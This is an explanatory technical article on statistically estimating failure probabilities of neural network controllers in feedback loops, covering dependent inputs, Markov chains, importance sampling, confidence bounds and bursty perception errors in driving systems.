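# Statistical verification of neural network controllers whose successive inputs are dependent

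## Neural networks in feedback loops and the meaning of dependent inputs

A neural network controller is a network whose outputs steer a system, for example by turning a car's front wheels or setting an aircraft's climb rate. Statistical verification uses many simulated or recorded runs to estimate how often such a system violates a stated safety requirement. Formal verification is stricter and aims to prove that no permitted starting state leads to a violation. Both can be applied to the network alone or to the network together with the system it steers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2025), which covers a yearly competition between formal verification tools, calls the first kind of problem open-loop and the second closed-loop.

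Proofs about the closed loop are hard to get. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) explains that a formal tool has to follow the loop step by step, accumulating approximation error at each step, and that there is no established mathematical description of all the images a camera might deliver. A statistical method only needs a way to run the system, and it gives an estimate with a margin of error instead of a proof. The simplest statistical methods assume independent observations, but a controller in a loop influences its own later inputs.

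### The loop, a run and a safety requirement

Take a car that keeps its lane by camera. At time step $t$ the state $s_t$ comprises the car's position, heading and speed together with the road and traffic around it. The observation $o_t$ is the camera image and the action $a_t$ is the steering angle that the network computes from it. The disturbance $x_t$ collects everything left to chance in that step: a gust of wind, glare on the lens, a sudden move by another driver. One turn of the loop is then

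$$o_t = h(s_t, x_t), \qquad a_t = N(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, x_t),$$

where $h$ stands for the camera, $N$ for the network and $g$ for the physics of the car and its surroundings. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, give a more general version in which the observation, the action and the next state are each random draws. The probabilities of the disturbances may depend on the state, since gusts are stronger on a bridge than in a tunnel.

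A controller and the system it steers form a closed loop when they are connected in this way. A run, or trajectory, $\tau$ is one sequence of states, observations and actions from a starting state to a fixed end time. A safety requirement classifies each run as safe or a failure. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) put three publicly available steering networks into a driving simulator and recorded the car's greatest distance from the lane centre during each run, $f(\tau)$. The car has left its lane when this distance reaches $\gamma = 1.5$ metres, so a run fails when $f(\tau) \ge \gamma$.

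### Failure probability, error rate and hourly rate

The failure probability is the expected value, over whole runs, of an indicator that equals 1 for a failed run and 0 for a safe one:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(\tau) \ge \gamma\}\big].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of runs that arises from the starting states, the loop and the disturbances in normal operation. Each run contributes one yes or no, however many images it contains. The value of $\mu$ depends on $p$. In the experiment by Ul Haq and colleagues, cars steered by two of the networks strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre in 76 of 90 scenarios. The experimenters had built the scenarios to cover every pairing of attributes such as weather and road type, so the resulting 84% is weak evidence of how often the same cars would stray in ordinary traffic.

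The per-input error rate is the share of images on which the steering angle is wrong by more than some tolerance. It does not determine the probability that a run contains an error, which also depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. Suppose a run has 1,000 images and the network errs on each with probability 0.1%. If the errors are independent, a run contains at least one with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. If instead one run in a thousand is wrong on every image and the others have no errors, that probability is only 0.1%, although the per-input rate is the same.

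One bad steering angle that lasts a twentieth of a second will seldom carry a car out of its lane, but a long series of tolerable errors can. Ul Haq and colleagues show a run in which the network's error, measured image by image on a prepared sequence, stayed below 1° throughout, but the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre when the network controlled it. Over all 90 scenarios, the two ways of testing disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of cases for the three networks. In all but two of these disagreements, the network passed the image-by-image test and failed in the loop. The exact shares depend on thresholds that the experimenters chose (an average error of 2.5° and a drift of about a metre), but there is little doubt about the direction of the disagreement.

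Converting a failure probability per run into a failure rate per hour requires further assumptions. If a 50-second run fails with probability 0.0001, an hour contains 72 such runs and the expected number of failures is about 0.007. This conversion is valid only if the starting states of the test runs resemble the states a car is in at random moments of a long drive. A test that always starts with the car centred on a straight road underestimates the hourly failure rate.

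### How a controller changes its own inputs

Another weakness of the per-input error rate is that it depends on who was driving when the inputs were collected. Under a good human driver, the camera records almost only well-centred views. A network that lets the car drift will receive views from the edge of the lane, which may be rare in its training data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the controller's predictions affect its future inputs, which breaks the assumption of independent, identically distributed data that most learning theory relies on.

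Suppose a network errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that an expert visits. Ross and colleagues also show that under the network's own control, the expected number of errors over $T$ steps can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$, rather than $T\epsilon$, because an early error may lead to unfamiliar states in which every later output is wrong too. They cite a sequence-prediction problem, in which each output becomes the next input, with an exact formula for the expected number of errors. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1000$, the formula gives about 284 errors, compared with one when the inputs are correct.

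This is a worst case, and feedback also corrects mistakes. A second result in the same paper assumes that one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the run if $u$ stays small. But this bound holds only when $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the states the network visits, and measuring that rate requires letting the network control the system.

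*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of simple turns at junctions, measured how often the path planned by one driving model strayed more than a metre from the human driver's path two seconds ahead. This happened on 2–3% of the frames inside a junction when the model planned from the human driver's positions, and on 12% once it drove on from its own. The task and the tolerance were the same, so a tester with only the human's drive would have understated the per-input error rate by a factor of four to six.

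The same study reports a wider gap for whole turns. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded drives, four models planned 86–95% of turns successfully, but they completed 9–68% of turns in three closed-loop simulators. The two tests used different scenes and pass rules, so the feedback loop may not account for the whole difference, although the closed-loop rule was more lenient.

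A simulator's artificial images could themselves increase a driving model's prediction error. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three driving models on recorded images and on reconstructed images of the same drives, and found similar prediction errors on both. Along a drive that one of these models steered itself, the error was much larger, especially for predictions further ahead. However, their check applies only to images near the recorded path. The reconstruction gets worse farther away, so some of the additional error there may come from the images.

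Models sometimes correct errors before they build up. Gao and colleagues started cars with small errors in heading or speed 25 metres before a junction, and the models had removed these errors by 10 metres before it. The models tolerated much smaller errors inside the junction. Rotating the car by 4° at the entry, in a direction that depended on the model, caused failures in between a fifth and a third of the turns that the model otherwise completed.

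Tests on recorded inputs are still of some use as a guide. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), work at the driverless-car company Waymo found that closed-loop failure rates follow a power law in the open-loop loss within one family of network designs, but that this relation does not hold across families. A developer may therefore be able to rank networks within a family by their performance on recordings. Estimating the failure probability, however, requires runs under the controller in question. A retrained network needs new runs because it is a different controller with a different distribution of inputs.

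### Markov chains and memory

Samples are independent and identically distributed when each comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another, as with tosses of one coin. The states of a car in successive moments are nothing like this. The usual model for them is a Markov chain, a random sequence whose next state depends only on the present state:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t).$$

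The transition model is the right-hand side for every pair of states. A distribution $\rho$ over states is stationary if one step of the chain leaves it unchanged, that is, if $\rho(s') = \sum_s \rho(s)\,P(s' \mid s)$.

A toy version of the lane-keeping car has two states, centred and drifted. At each step, a centred car drifts with probability 2% and a drifted car recovers with probability 18%. In the stationary distribution the car is drifted 10% of the time, since the flow out of the centred state, 0.9 × 0.02, then equals the flow back, 0.1 × 0.18. Suppose the car leaves the road after five drifted steps in a row. If each step's state were drawn independently with the same 10% share, the probability that five given consecutive steps are all drifted would be 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. In the two-state chain it is 0.1 × 0.82⁴, or about 4.5%.

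A run with a fixed end time may end before the distribution of its state gets close to the stationary distribution. In the toy chain, a car that starts centred has a 6.7% probability of being in the drifted state after five steps and 9.9% after twenty, but the starting state may affect a real system for far longer. Long-run averages can therefore differ from the probabilities for a short run.

The closed loop above is a Markov chain in $s_t$ if the network is fixed and the disturbance depends on nothing earlier than the present state. The sequence of camera images is generally not a Markov chain, because a single image does not show the car's speed, and earlier images therefore help predict the next one even when the current image is known. Some networks also have memory. Chauffeur, one of the three that Ul Haq and colleagues tested, computes its steering angle from the previous 100 images.

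Adding the stored images to the state restores the Markov property. At each step the newest image enters the store and the oldest drops out, so the next enlarged state depends only on the present one and a fresh disturbance. The same method works for a gust that lasts several seconds, if the current wind speed is added to the state.

A state enlarged to hold a hundred images has so many possible values that nobody could estimate a table of its transition probabilities from data. A simulator doesn't need the table, because it only has to produce one next state at a time. Analysts who want explicit probabilities merge states into a few coarse ones, which may break the Markov property again, and estimate the probabilities from limited records. Badings (2025), in a doctoral thesis on this problem, treats the transition probabilities as uncertain, either confined to a known set or described by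 a probability distribution of their own.

### Two estimators

Plain Monte Carlo estimation simulates $N$ runs independently and takes the share that fail:

$$\hat\mu_{\mathrm{MC}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(\tau_i) \ge \gamma\}.$$

The images within a run may depend on each other in any way, but the runs must be independent. A tester can ensure this by drawing a new starting state and new disturbances for each run. The method needs many runs when failures are rare. Delecki and colleagues note that it may take billions when the failure probability is near one in a billion.

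Importance sampling draws runs from another distribution $q$, in which failures are common, and corrects for the change with weights:

$$\hat\mu_{\mathrm{IS}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\, \mathbf{1}\{f(\tau_i) \ge \gamma\}.$$

Suppose a violent gust occurs in one of every 1,000 real runs, and the tester includes one in 500 of 1,000 simulated runs. Each simulated run with a gust then has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 200 of these runs fail and no calm run does, the estimated failure probability is 200 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0004. This estimate is right on average if every way of failing that is possible under $p$ is also possible under $q$.

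If the tester changes only the disturbances, the terms for the network and the physics cancel in the weight. The weight is then a product over time steps, where each factor is the real probability of a disturbance divided by its probability in the simulation. The tester can compute it without looking inside the network. In long runs, however, the product can become very large. A factor of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 21,000, and a few such weights can dominate the estimate.

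The best possible $q$ is the failure distribution, which is the distribution of runs given that they end in failure. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, write it as $p(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(\tau) \ge \gamma\}/\mu$. Every draw from it would have weight $\mu$, so a single run would give the exact answer. But computing the weight requires $\mu$, the quantity the tester wants to estimate, so in practice methods use a $q$ that approximates the failure distribution.

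### Dependence between inputs, between results and between draws

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is used in this subject mainly to sample the failure distribution, which nobody can draw from directly. MCMC runs an artificial Markov chain whose stationary distribution is the desired one. Each state of this chain can be a complete run of the car. The algorithm slightly changes the disturbances of the current run, or proposes a new run, and then accepts or rejects the result by a rule that uses only ratios of probabilities, so the unknown $\mu$ cancels. The standard algorithm of this kind is Metropolis–Hastings. It gives a tester examples of how failures happen, in roughly the proportions in which they would occur.

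Ordinary forward simulation reproduces the dependence between a controller's successive inputs, because the 401st image, for example, comes from the state that the first 400 actions produced. No separate model of the correlation is necessary, as long as the simulator represents the car, the camera and the disturbances correctly. Neither this dependence nor the fact that the closed loop is itself a Markov chain makes MCMC necessary.

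Test results from the same run can depend on one another. A tester who judges 1,000 images from one run has far fewer than 1,000 independent tests, because one faded lane marking may cause fifty errors in a row. An early result can also prevent later ones. On Odyssey, one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, the released models never reached 16–40% of the turns, mostly because the simulator had ended the drive after an earlier mistake.

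The loss can be measured by the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give the same precision as the correlated ones. Separate runs through the same scene can also be correlated. Gao and colleagues had every model drive each of 99 turns from eight slightly different starts. For one model, UniAD, they report a pass rate of 57% with a 95% interval from 42 to 72%. Treating all 792 drives as independent would have given an interval of only about 3.5 points to either side. The published interval is as wide as one from roughly 42 independent drives.

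The MCMC algorithm itself makes successive draws dependent. It proposes each draw from the previous one, and repeats the previous one if it rejects the proposal, so neighbouring draws may be nearly identical. Here too the effective sample size is smaller than the number of draws, but a different proposal rule would change it even if the car, the network and the road stayed the same. If the MCMC chain moves slowly, it can also miss entire types of failure. For instance, a chain that starts with a departure to the right may never draw a departure to the left.

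## Independent simulated runs of three control systems

Testers can keep their results independent by starting every run afresh and counting one result per run. Zarei, Wang and Pajic did this in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) for three simulated systems with neural network controllers: a car in a valley, a two-legged robot and a levitating magnet. They used statistical model checking, a form of statistical verification in which a program checks each run against a formally stated requirement. Formal verification was not an option for the robot at the time because its network had layers of 400 neurons, too many for Verisig, a leading tool.

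For each system, Zarei and colleagues asked whether the probability that a run meets the requirement is above or below a threshold such as 90%. Their algorithm simulates runs until it can give an answer at 95% or 99% confidence. They repeated every test 100 times and took the majority answer.

### The car, the robot and the magnet

The car has to reach the top of the hill on its right within 4, 7 or 10 seconds. A network with one layer of 25 neurons and one of 15 controls the driving force. Only the starting position and speed are random, with normal distributions cut off at the limits of the track.

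The robot's network receives 29 measurements and sets six torques, one at each ankle, knee and hip. The robot has to cover a distance of 2.4 or 3.0 (in the model's units) in five seconds without falling, straying sideways or tilting by more than 45°. The starting positions and velocities of the feet are random.

The third controller adjusts the current in an electromagnet so that a magnet above it follows a reference signal. Its network has seven hidden layers of five neurons each and also receives a few past inputs and outputs. The error in the magnet's position, added up over five seconds, must stay below 1.00, 1.05 or 1.10. The size of a step in the reference signal is random.

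| Requirement | Probability of meeting it | Average runs per test, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Car reaches the top within 4 s | below 30% | 4–34 |
| Car reaches the top within 7 s | 30–60% | 5–120 |
| Car reaches the top within 10 s | 60–90% | 7–160 |
| Robot covers 2.4 safely | 88–98% | 13–74 |
| Robot covers 3.0 safely | 80–88% | 11–160 |
| Magnet's error stays below 1.00 | below 50% | 4–16 |
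| Magnet's error stays below 1.05 | below 50% | 5–36 |
| Magnet's error stays below 1.10 | 50–70% | 9–330 |

For the car and the magnet, these verdicts follow Zarei and colleagues' definition of the algorithm, in which "true" means that the probability is below the threshold. Their discussion departs from this definition, but under the opposite reading the car would be less likely to reach the top within ten seconds than within four, which is impossible. The robot's results are consistent only if the printed thresholds of 2%, 12% and 20% are permitted failure probabilities.

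The study showed that the method could handle a network too large for the formal tools available at the time, but not that any of the controllers was safe, since the robot failed even its easier task in at least 2% of runs. A few hundred runs were enough because the questions needed only rough answers.

### One result per run

The measurements within each of these runs are strongly correlated, but each run still counts as a single pass or fail. If the runs are independent and each fails with the same probability $\mu$, the number of failures $X$ in $N$ runs has a binomial distribution:

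$$P(X = k) = \binom{N}{k}\, \mu^k (1-\mu)^{N-k}.$$

This formula does not depend on the length of a run or on any relation between its steps, so any confidence interval for a binomial proportion is valid for the closed loop.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing controllers supplied by outside vendors, resets the simulator before each run to keep the runs independent. They would not be independent if the wind at the end of one run carried over into the next, or if a controller with memory, like the magnet's, kept measurements from an earlier run.

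### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Suppose that $k$ of $N$ runs failed. A value of $\mu$ is implausibly high if it makes so few failures very unlikely. The probability of $k$ or fewer failures is

$$F_k(\mu) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, \mu^j (1-\mu)^{N-j},$$

and it falls steadily as $\mu$ rises. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is the value $U$ at which $F_k(U) = \delta$.

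This bound is too low only if the observed $k$ is so small that $F_k(\mu) < \delta$ at the true $\mu$. Counts that small have a combined probability below $\delta$, so the bound is too low with probability at most $\delta$, for every $N$ and every $\mu$. A two-sided interval allows an error probability of $\delta/2$ at each end. Its upper limit solves $F_k(U) = \delta/2$, and its lower limit is the value at which $k$ or more failures have probability $\delta/2$.

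With no failures, the equation for the one-sided bound becomes $(1-U)^N = \delta$, which gives

$$U = 1 - \delta^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

If none of $N$ runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about $(\ln 20)/N$, or roughly $3/N$. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is about $3.7/N$.

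By the same formula, the robot's published average of 13 runs is too low. To conclude at 99% confidence that more than 80% of runs pass, a tester needs at least 21 runs, even if all of them pass, because $0.8^{20}$ is still above 0.01. The published average is therefore either wrong or refers to something other than single runs.

GS and colleagues used the bound on a larger scale, with 10,000 runs for each controller and noise setting. Their best controller for a simulated walking robot failed its task in 81 runs but never broke the safety limit. The upper bounds were 0.04% on the probability of a safety violation and 1.04% on the probability of any failure. They wanted 90% confidence in all nine noise settings at once, which required about 98.9% confidence in each, so the zero-failure bound was $4.5/N$ instead of $3/N$.

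Many programs use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share for 95% confidence. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point, as if failure were impossible. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call such methods unsound because their intervals miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level allows, and recommend Clopper–Pearson instead.

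The guarantee also depends on fixing the number of runs in advance. Zarei and colleagues instead recalculated the confidence after each batch and stopped when it reached the target, so each batch added another chance of stopping with a wrong answer. If the true probability is just below a threshold of 50%, their algorithm will still stop eventually, and almost half the time it will conclude that the probability is above the threshold. Budde and colleagues reject a similar rule that stops once the interval is narrow enough.

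The least reliable test in the 2020 study, one of those close to a threshold, was for the magnet with an error limit of 1.10 and a threshold of 50%. Eight of its 100 repetitions at 95% confidence disagreed with the majority. Eight or more disagreements would occur about one time in eight even if the error rate were exactly 5%, so this result alone is weak evidence of a flaw.

A tester can avoid the problem by calculating beforehand how many runs the worst case requires. Budde and colleagues calculate that an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence requires 9,701 runs with the Clopper–Pearson method. The Okamoto bound, a simpler formula that several tools use, requires 18,445.

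### The cost of rare failures

A margin of one percentage point is of no use if failures occur once in a million runs, because an estimate of zero would be well within it. The error has to be small relative to $\mu$. The result of one run has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, so the share of failures in $N$ independent runs has standard error $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/N}$. Dividing by $\mu$ gives the relative standard error:

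$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{N\mu}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\mu}}.$$

For a relative error of 10%, the expected number of failures, $N\mu$, must be 100. If $\mu$ is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. Halving the relative error takes four times as many.

Showing only that failures are rarer than one in a million takes fewer runs, about three million without a failure for 95% confidence. But a system whose true failure probability is one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million runs without a failure. A system must be considerably safer than the target to have a good chance of passing the test.

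Whether 100 million runs are practical depends on the simulator's speed. The timings that Zarei and colleagues report for a desktop computer imply about 35 hours for the car, but more than six months for the magnet. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs, and so can multilevel splitting, which estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones.

### A network inside a Markov decision process

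A tester can estimate the failure probability separately for each starting state instead of setting one threshold for the whole system. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) does this for a simple driving game. It models the game as a Markov decision process, which is like a Markov chain except that the probabilities of the next state also depend on an action chosen in the current state. Such a process has no single failure probability until there is a rule for choosing actions.

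The network supplies the rule. If $\pi(s)$ is the action it picks in state $s$, and $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a$, the result is an ordinary Markov chain with

$$P(s' \mid s) = T(s' \mid s, \pi(s)).$$

The program simulates the chain in independent runs. If the network picks an action that the current state does not allow, the chain enters a special stalled state and stays there.

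In the game Racetrack, a car on a grid has to reach a finish line without hitting a wall. The car's state is its position and velocity, and at each step the network picks one of nine accelerations. The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Each acceleration has a 20% chance of failing and leaving the velocity unchanged, which simulates a slippery road. Gros and colleagues estimated the probabilities of crashing and of finishing for every starting square, with an error of at most one percentage point at 95% confidence.

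The best networks' crash probability was mostly below 10% on the smallest of three tracks, but above 50% from sizeable parts of the other two. On one of the larger tracks, the researchers also raised the slip rate to 50% and used exhaustive model checking to calculate the best possible performance. The network came close to this optimum only near the finish line, so slipperiness alone did not explain its failures elsewhere.

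The maps also showed faults that were not visible in the training score. When the researchers extended training on that track from 70,000 to 90,000 episodes, the average reward rose slightly, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen the later network. But the probability of finishing from an area near the start fell below 25%.

The main advantage of statistical model checking over exhaustive methods is that it does not have to store all possible states. Gros and colleagues enlarged one track until the model had almost 150 million states, and the number of runs per starting square hardly changed. That number depended more on the network. Networks that nearly always crashed or nearly always finished needed fewer runs than mediocre ones.

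The method treats the network as a black box, but *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the method needs a formal model of the task that a computer can run. The Racetrack network also receives the car's exact position and speed. Gros and colleagues leave networks that use camera images to future research.

To connect a trained network to a model checker, Gros and colleagues exported the network's weights and rebuilt it inside their own tool. Bernardeschi, Cococcioni and Pagani instead built an interface that lets a model in UPPAAL SMC call a network in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library (*Validation of Neural Network-Based Controllers in Closed Loop Systems with UPPAAL SMC*, 2026). UPPAAL SMC simulates networks of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and gives them random behaviour (Bulychev, David and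 colleagues, *UPPAAL-SMC*, 2012).

A tester can therefore describe the controlled system in UPPAAL SMC and run the original network inside the loop. Fixing the number of runs in advance is safer. When Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings, UPPAAL SMC used Clopper–Pearson correctly for a fixed number of runs, but used the unsound stopping rule when the user asked for a given precision.

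### Certifying a set of starting states

Engineers often have a set of starting states from which a simplified model predicts safe runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, test such a set in a more accurate simulator and put an upper bound on the probability that a run from a random state in the set fails. They certify the set if the bound is low enough.

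Failures tend to cluster in a small part of the set, so the method first looks for that part. It fits a statistical model to trial runs to predict where failures lie, and uses the model to choose uncertain points near the boundary for the next trials. It then encloses the suspected region in a simple shape. In the main test, it draws a share $\alpha$ of starts from this region and the rest from the normal distribution of starts.

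Each failed run gets an importance weight. The weight here depends only on the run's starting state, so it is not a product of factors from each time step. No weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, because the test always includes some ordinary starts.

The weighted results are no longer simple zeros and ones, so the Clopper–Pearson interval does not apply. Dietrich and colleagues replace it with a bound that uses the variance of the results. Let $\bar Z$ be the average weighted result and $\hat V$ its sample variance. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the failure probability is at most

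$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2 \hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7 \ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)(1-\alpha)}.$$

When $\hat V$ is small, the last term dominates and the margin shrinks roughly as $1/N$, whereas the margin of a binomial bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

The first test simulated a car that must brake behind another. The candidate set was based on braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². The researchers estimated the true failure probability at 0.845% from 100 million plain runs. The new bound approached this value at close to the $1/N$ rate, but it cannot keep that rate indefinitely because a test that mixes in ordinary starts always leaves some variance.

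The second system was a drone that had to rise above 0.92 metres within a second and then stay between that height and 1.5 metres. With a million runs and a permitted error probability of one in a million, the new method gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure probability, compared with 1.43% for the binomial bound. The reference value from 100 million runs was 1.37%. The improvement is small, and failures at this rate are common enough for plain sampling to work well. The drone also had a conventional controller, and the braking example does not involve a neural network either. The method needs only a simulator and would work with a neural network controller, but its benefit there is untested.

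### What the simulator has to get right

All these methods assume that the simulator produces runs with the same probabilities as the real system. The confidence level covers only the error from simulating a limited number of runs. More runs cannot correct a wrong model of the physics, the sensors or the starting states. In the 2020 study, for example, the car's 60–90% figure holds only for one chosen distribution of starting states.

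The noise model can matter just as much. One controller that GS and colleagues tested failed in 2.9% of runs without noise. When they added noise to both its observations and its actions at their highest setting, it failed in 68% of runs with Gaussian noise and 48% with uniform noise. Each figure comes from 10,000 runs, with a sampling error of at most about one percentage point. A tester who chose the wrong noise model would therefore get a precise estimate that is off by 20 percentage points.

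In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022), Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues cite earlier work in which controllers verified as safe in simulation performed poorly in the real world. They propose recording runs of both the model and the real system, and using the difference between them to calculate an upper limit on how much the real risk can exceed the model's. This limit is only useful if the two systems behave similarly.

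The simulator also has to reproduce any dependence between successive disturbances. In Racetrack, whether an acceleration fails does not depend on whether the previous one did. On a real road, ice comes in patches, so a car that has just slipped is more likely to slip again. Independent runs would correctly estimate the failure probability on an icy road only if the simulator included those patches.

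## Missed detections that come in bursts in a driving system

Missed detections can cluster in time. The object detector in a driverless car marks the vehicles and pedestrians in each frame from a camera or a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If the detector misses a vehicle in one frame because of glare or an unusual shape, it will often miss the same vehicle in the next. Two detectors with the same error rate per frame can therefore lead to very different failure probabilities for the driverless car, depending on how their misses cluster.

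### The same miss rate with and without bursts

Suppose a detector misses the car ahead in 10% of frames. The misses may be independent, or they may follow a two-state Markov chain in which a miss is followed by another miss with probability $b = 0.7$ and a detection is followed by a miss with probability $a$. For the stationary share of misses to be 10%, $0.9a$ must equal $0.1 \times 0.3$, so $a = 1/30$.

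Now let a run of 100 frames fail if it contains three misses in a row. To find the failure probability, let $d_t$, $m_t$ and $n_t$ be the probabilities that the run has not failed by frame $t$ and that the latest streak of misses has length 0, 1 or 2. Then

$$d_{t+1} = (1-a)\,d_t + (1-b)(m_t + n_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = a\,d_t, \qquad n_{t+1} = b\,m_t,$$

starting from $d_1 = 0.9$, $m_1 = 0.1$ and $n_1 = 0$. The probability of failing at the next frame is $b\,n_t$. In the chain, the three values at frame 3 are 0.90, 0.03 and 0.021, so 4.9% of runs have already failed. Independent misses are the special case $a = b = 0.1$, in which only 0.1% have failed by then. At frame 100 the three values add up to 0.200 in the chain and 0.915 with independent misses. The failure probabilities are therefore about 0.80 and 0.085.

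A rough count explains the gap. In 100 frames, independent misses form about nine separate streaks, but only 1% of streaks last at least three frames. The chain produces about three streaks in 100 frames, and 49% of them last that long.

The order reverses if a single miss counts as a failure. With independent misses, the failure probability is $1 - 0.9^{100}$, or about 0.99997. In the chain, a run without a miss needs a detection in the first frame and then 99 more, so the failure probability is $1 - 0.9 \times (29/30)^{99}$, or about 0.97. The chain's probability is lower because bursts concentrate the misses in fewer runs.

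| Misses in a row that count as a failure | Independent misses | Two-state chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99997 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | 0.53 |

Each additional miss makes a streak ten times less likely if misses are independent, but only 30% less likely in the chain. Bursts also make the miss rate harder to measure, because 100 frames from this chain have an effective sample size of about 20.

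### Perception error models

A tester can put such a chain into a driving simulator. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) replaces a car's sensors and detector with a perception error model, which takes the true list of surrounding objects from the simulator and returns the list that an imperfect detector might have reported. The simulator then doesn't have to produce artificial camera images, which take a lot of computing and may not resemble real ones.

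The full model has three parts. The first describes how the errors behave statistically and over time, the second divides the car's surroundings into zones by how well the sensors cover them, and the third covers conditions such as darkness or fog. A confusion matrix is a simpler error model that lists how often a network mistakes each situation for each of the others. It can also supply part of a transition model, as in the taxiing aircraft example below.

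Piazzoni and colleagues tested only the first part, using Apollo, an open-source driving program, in the LGSVL simulator. In the main scenario, the car approached another vehicle on a straight road and followed it to a red light. The vehicle ahead drove at an average of 7, 10 or 15 metres per second. A two-state chain determined whether Apollo received this vehicle in its list of objects. They varied the long-run share of time in the detected state from 0 to 100%, used average times of up to 10 seconds before a change of state, and repeated each experiment at least 30 times.

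The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, above which further detections made no visible difference. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if each gap was short enough. However, Piazzoni and colleagues report the two effects separately, and runs with very long gaps also tend to have fewer detections. The experiment therefore shows that gap length matters, but not exactly how much at a fixed detection rate.

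Frequent brief errors were more dangerous in a scenario with a pedestrian crossing the road, which the researchers designed to imitate a fatal crash of an experimental driverless car in March 2018. The detector saw the pedestrian in every frame, but with some probability Apollo lost the link to the previous frame and treated the pedestrian as a new object, so it could not calculate the pedestrian's speed. As that probability approached 50%, Apollo stopped predicting the pedestrian's path and did not brake. Apollo needed several linked frames in succession for the pedestrian, whereas it could follow a car already in its path with only occasional detections.

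Detection errors are also not always the main cause of a failure. When a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, Apollo performed badly even with perfect information. Random errors in the pedestrian's position, with a standard deviation of up to 12% of the distance, made little difference.

More frequent misses can cause collisions even if the gaps do not get longer. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, simulated a car that tries to keep a fixed distance from the car ahead. They modelled missed detections with a continuous-time Markov chain, which can change state at any moment and has transition rates instead of probabilities per frame. Gaps lasted a quarter of a second on average in every test. All four controllers kept the distance stable when the chain spent about 11% of the time in the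 missed state, but at about 43%, three of them lost stability and collisions occurred. This is compatible with the 2020 finding by Piazzoni and colleagues that the detection rate stopped mattering above a certain level, because the rate here fell from 89% to 57%, which is below that level.

The fourth controller coped because Yan and colleagues had designed it for the chain's transition rates. They also proved a condition under which the average squared error in distance and speed stays bounded, even though the controller has no distance measurement during a gap. The proof requires the designer to know the rates, which the researchers concede may change with weather, traffic and light. It does not give a failure probability, because a bounded average still allows rare large errors.

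Piazzoni and colleagues chose their error rates by hand, so their collision rates do not describe any real detector. In a 2023 follow-up, *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues estimated error models from Apollo's perception software and nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They are more cautious about gap length than in the earlier paper, writing that long gaps "may generate slightly higher safety concerns" than sporadic ones. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes another type of error, a bounded bias in the measurements.

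### Finding rare braking failures

Plain simulation with an error model becomes impractical when a crash needs a long series of misses. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) give the example of a detector that processes 20 images per second and misses 1% of them. If a crash requires a full second of misses, they put its probability at $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$.

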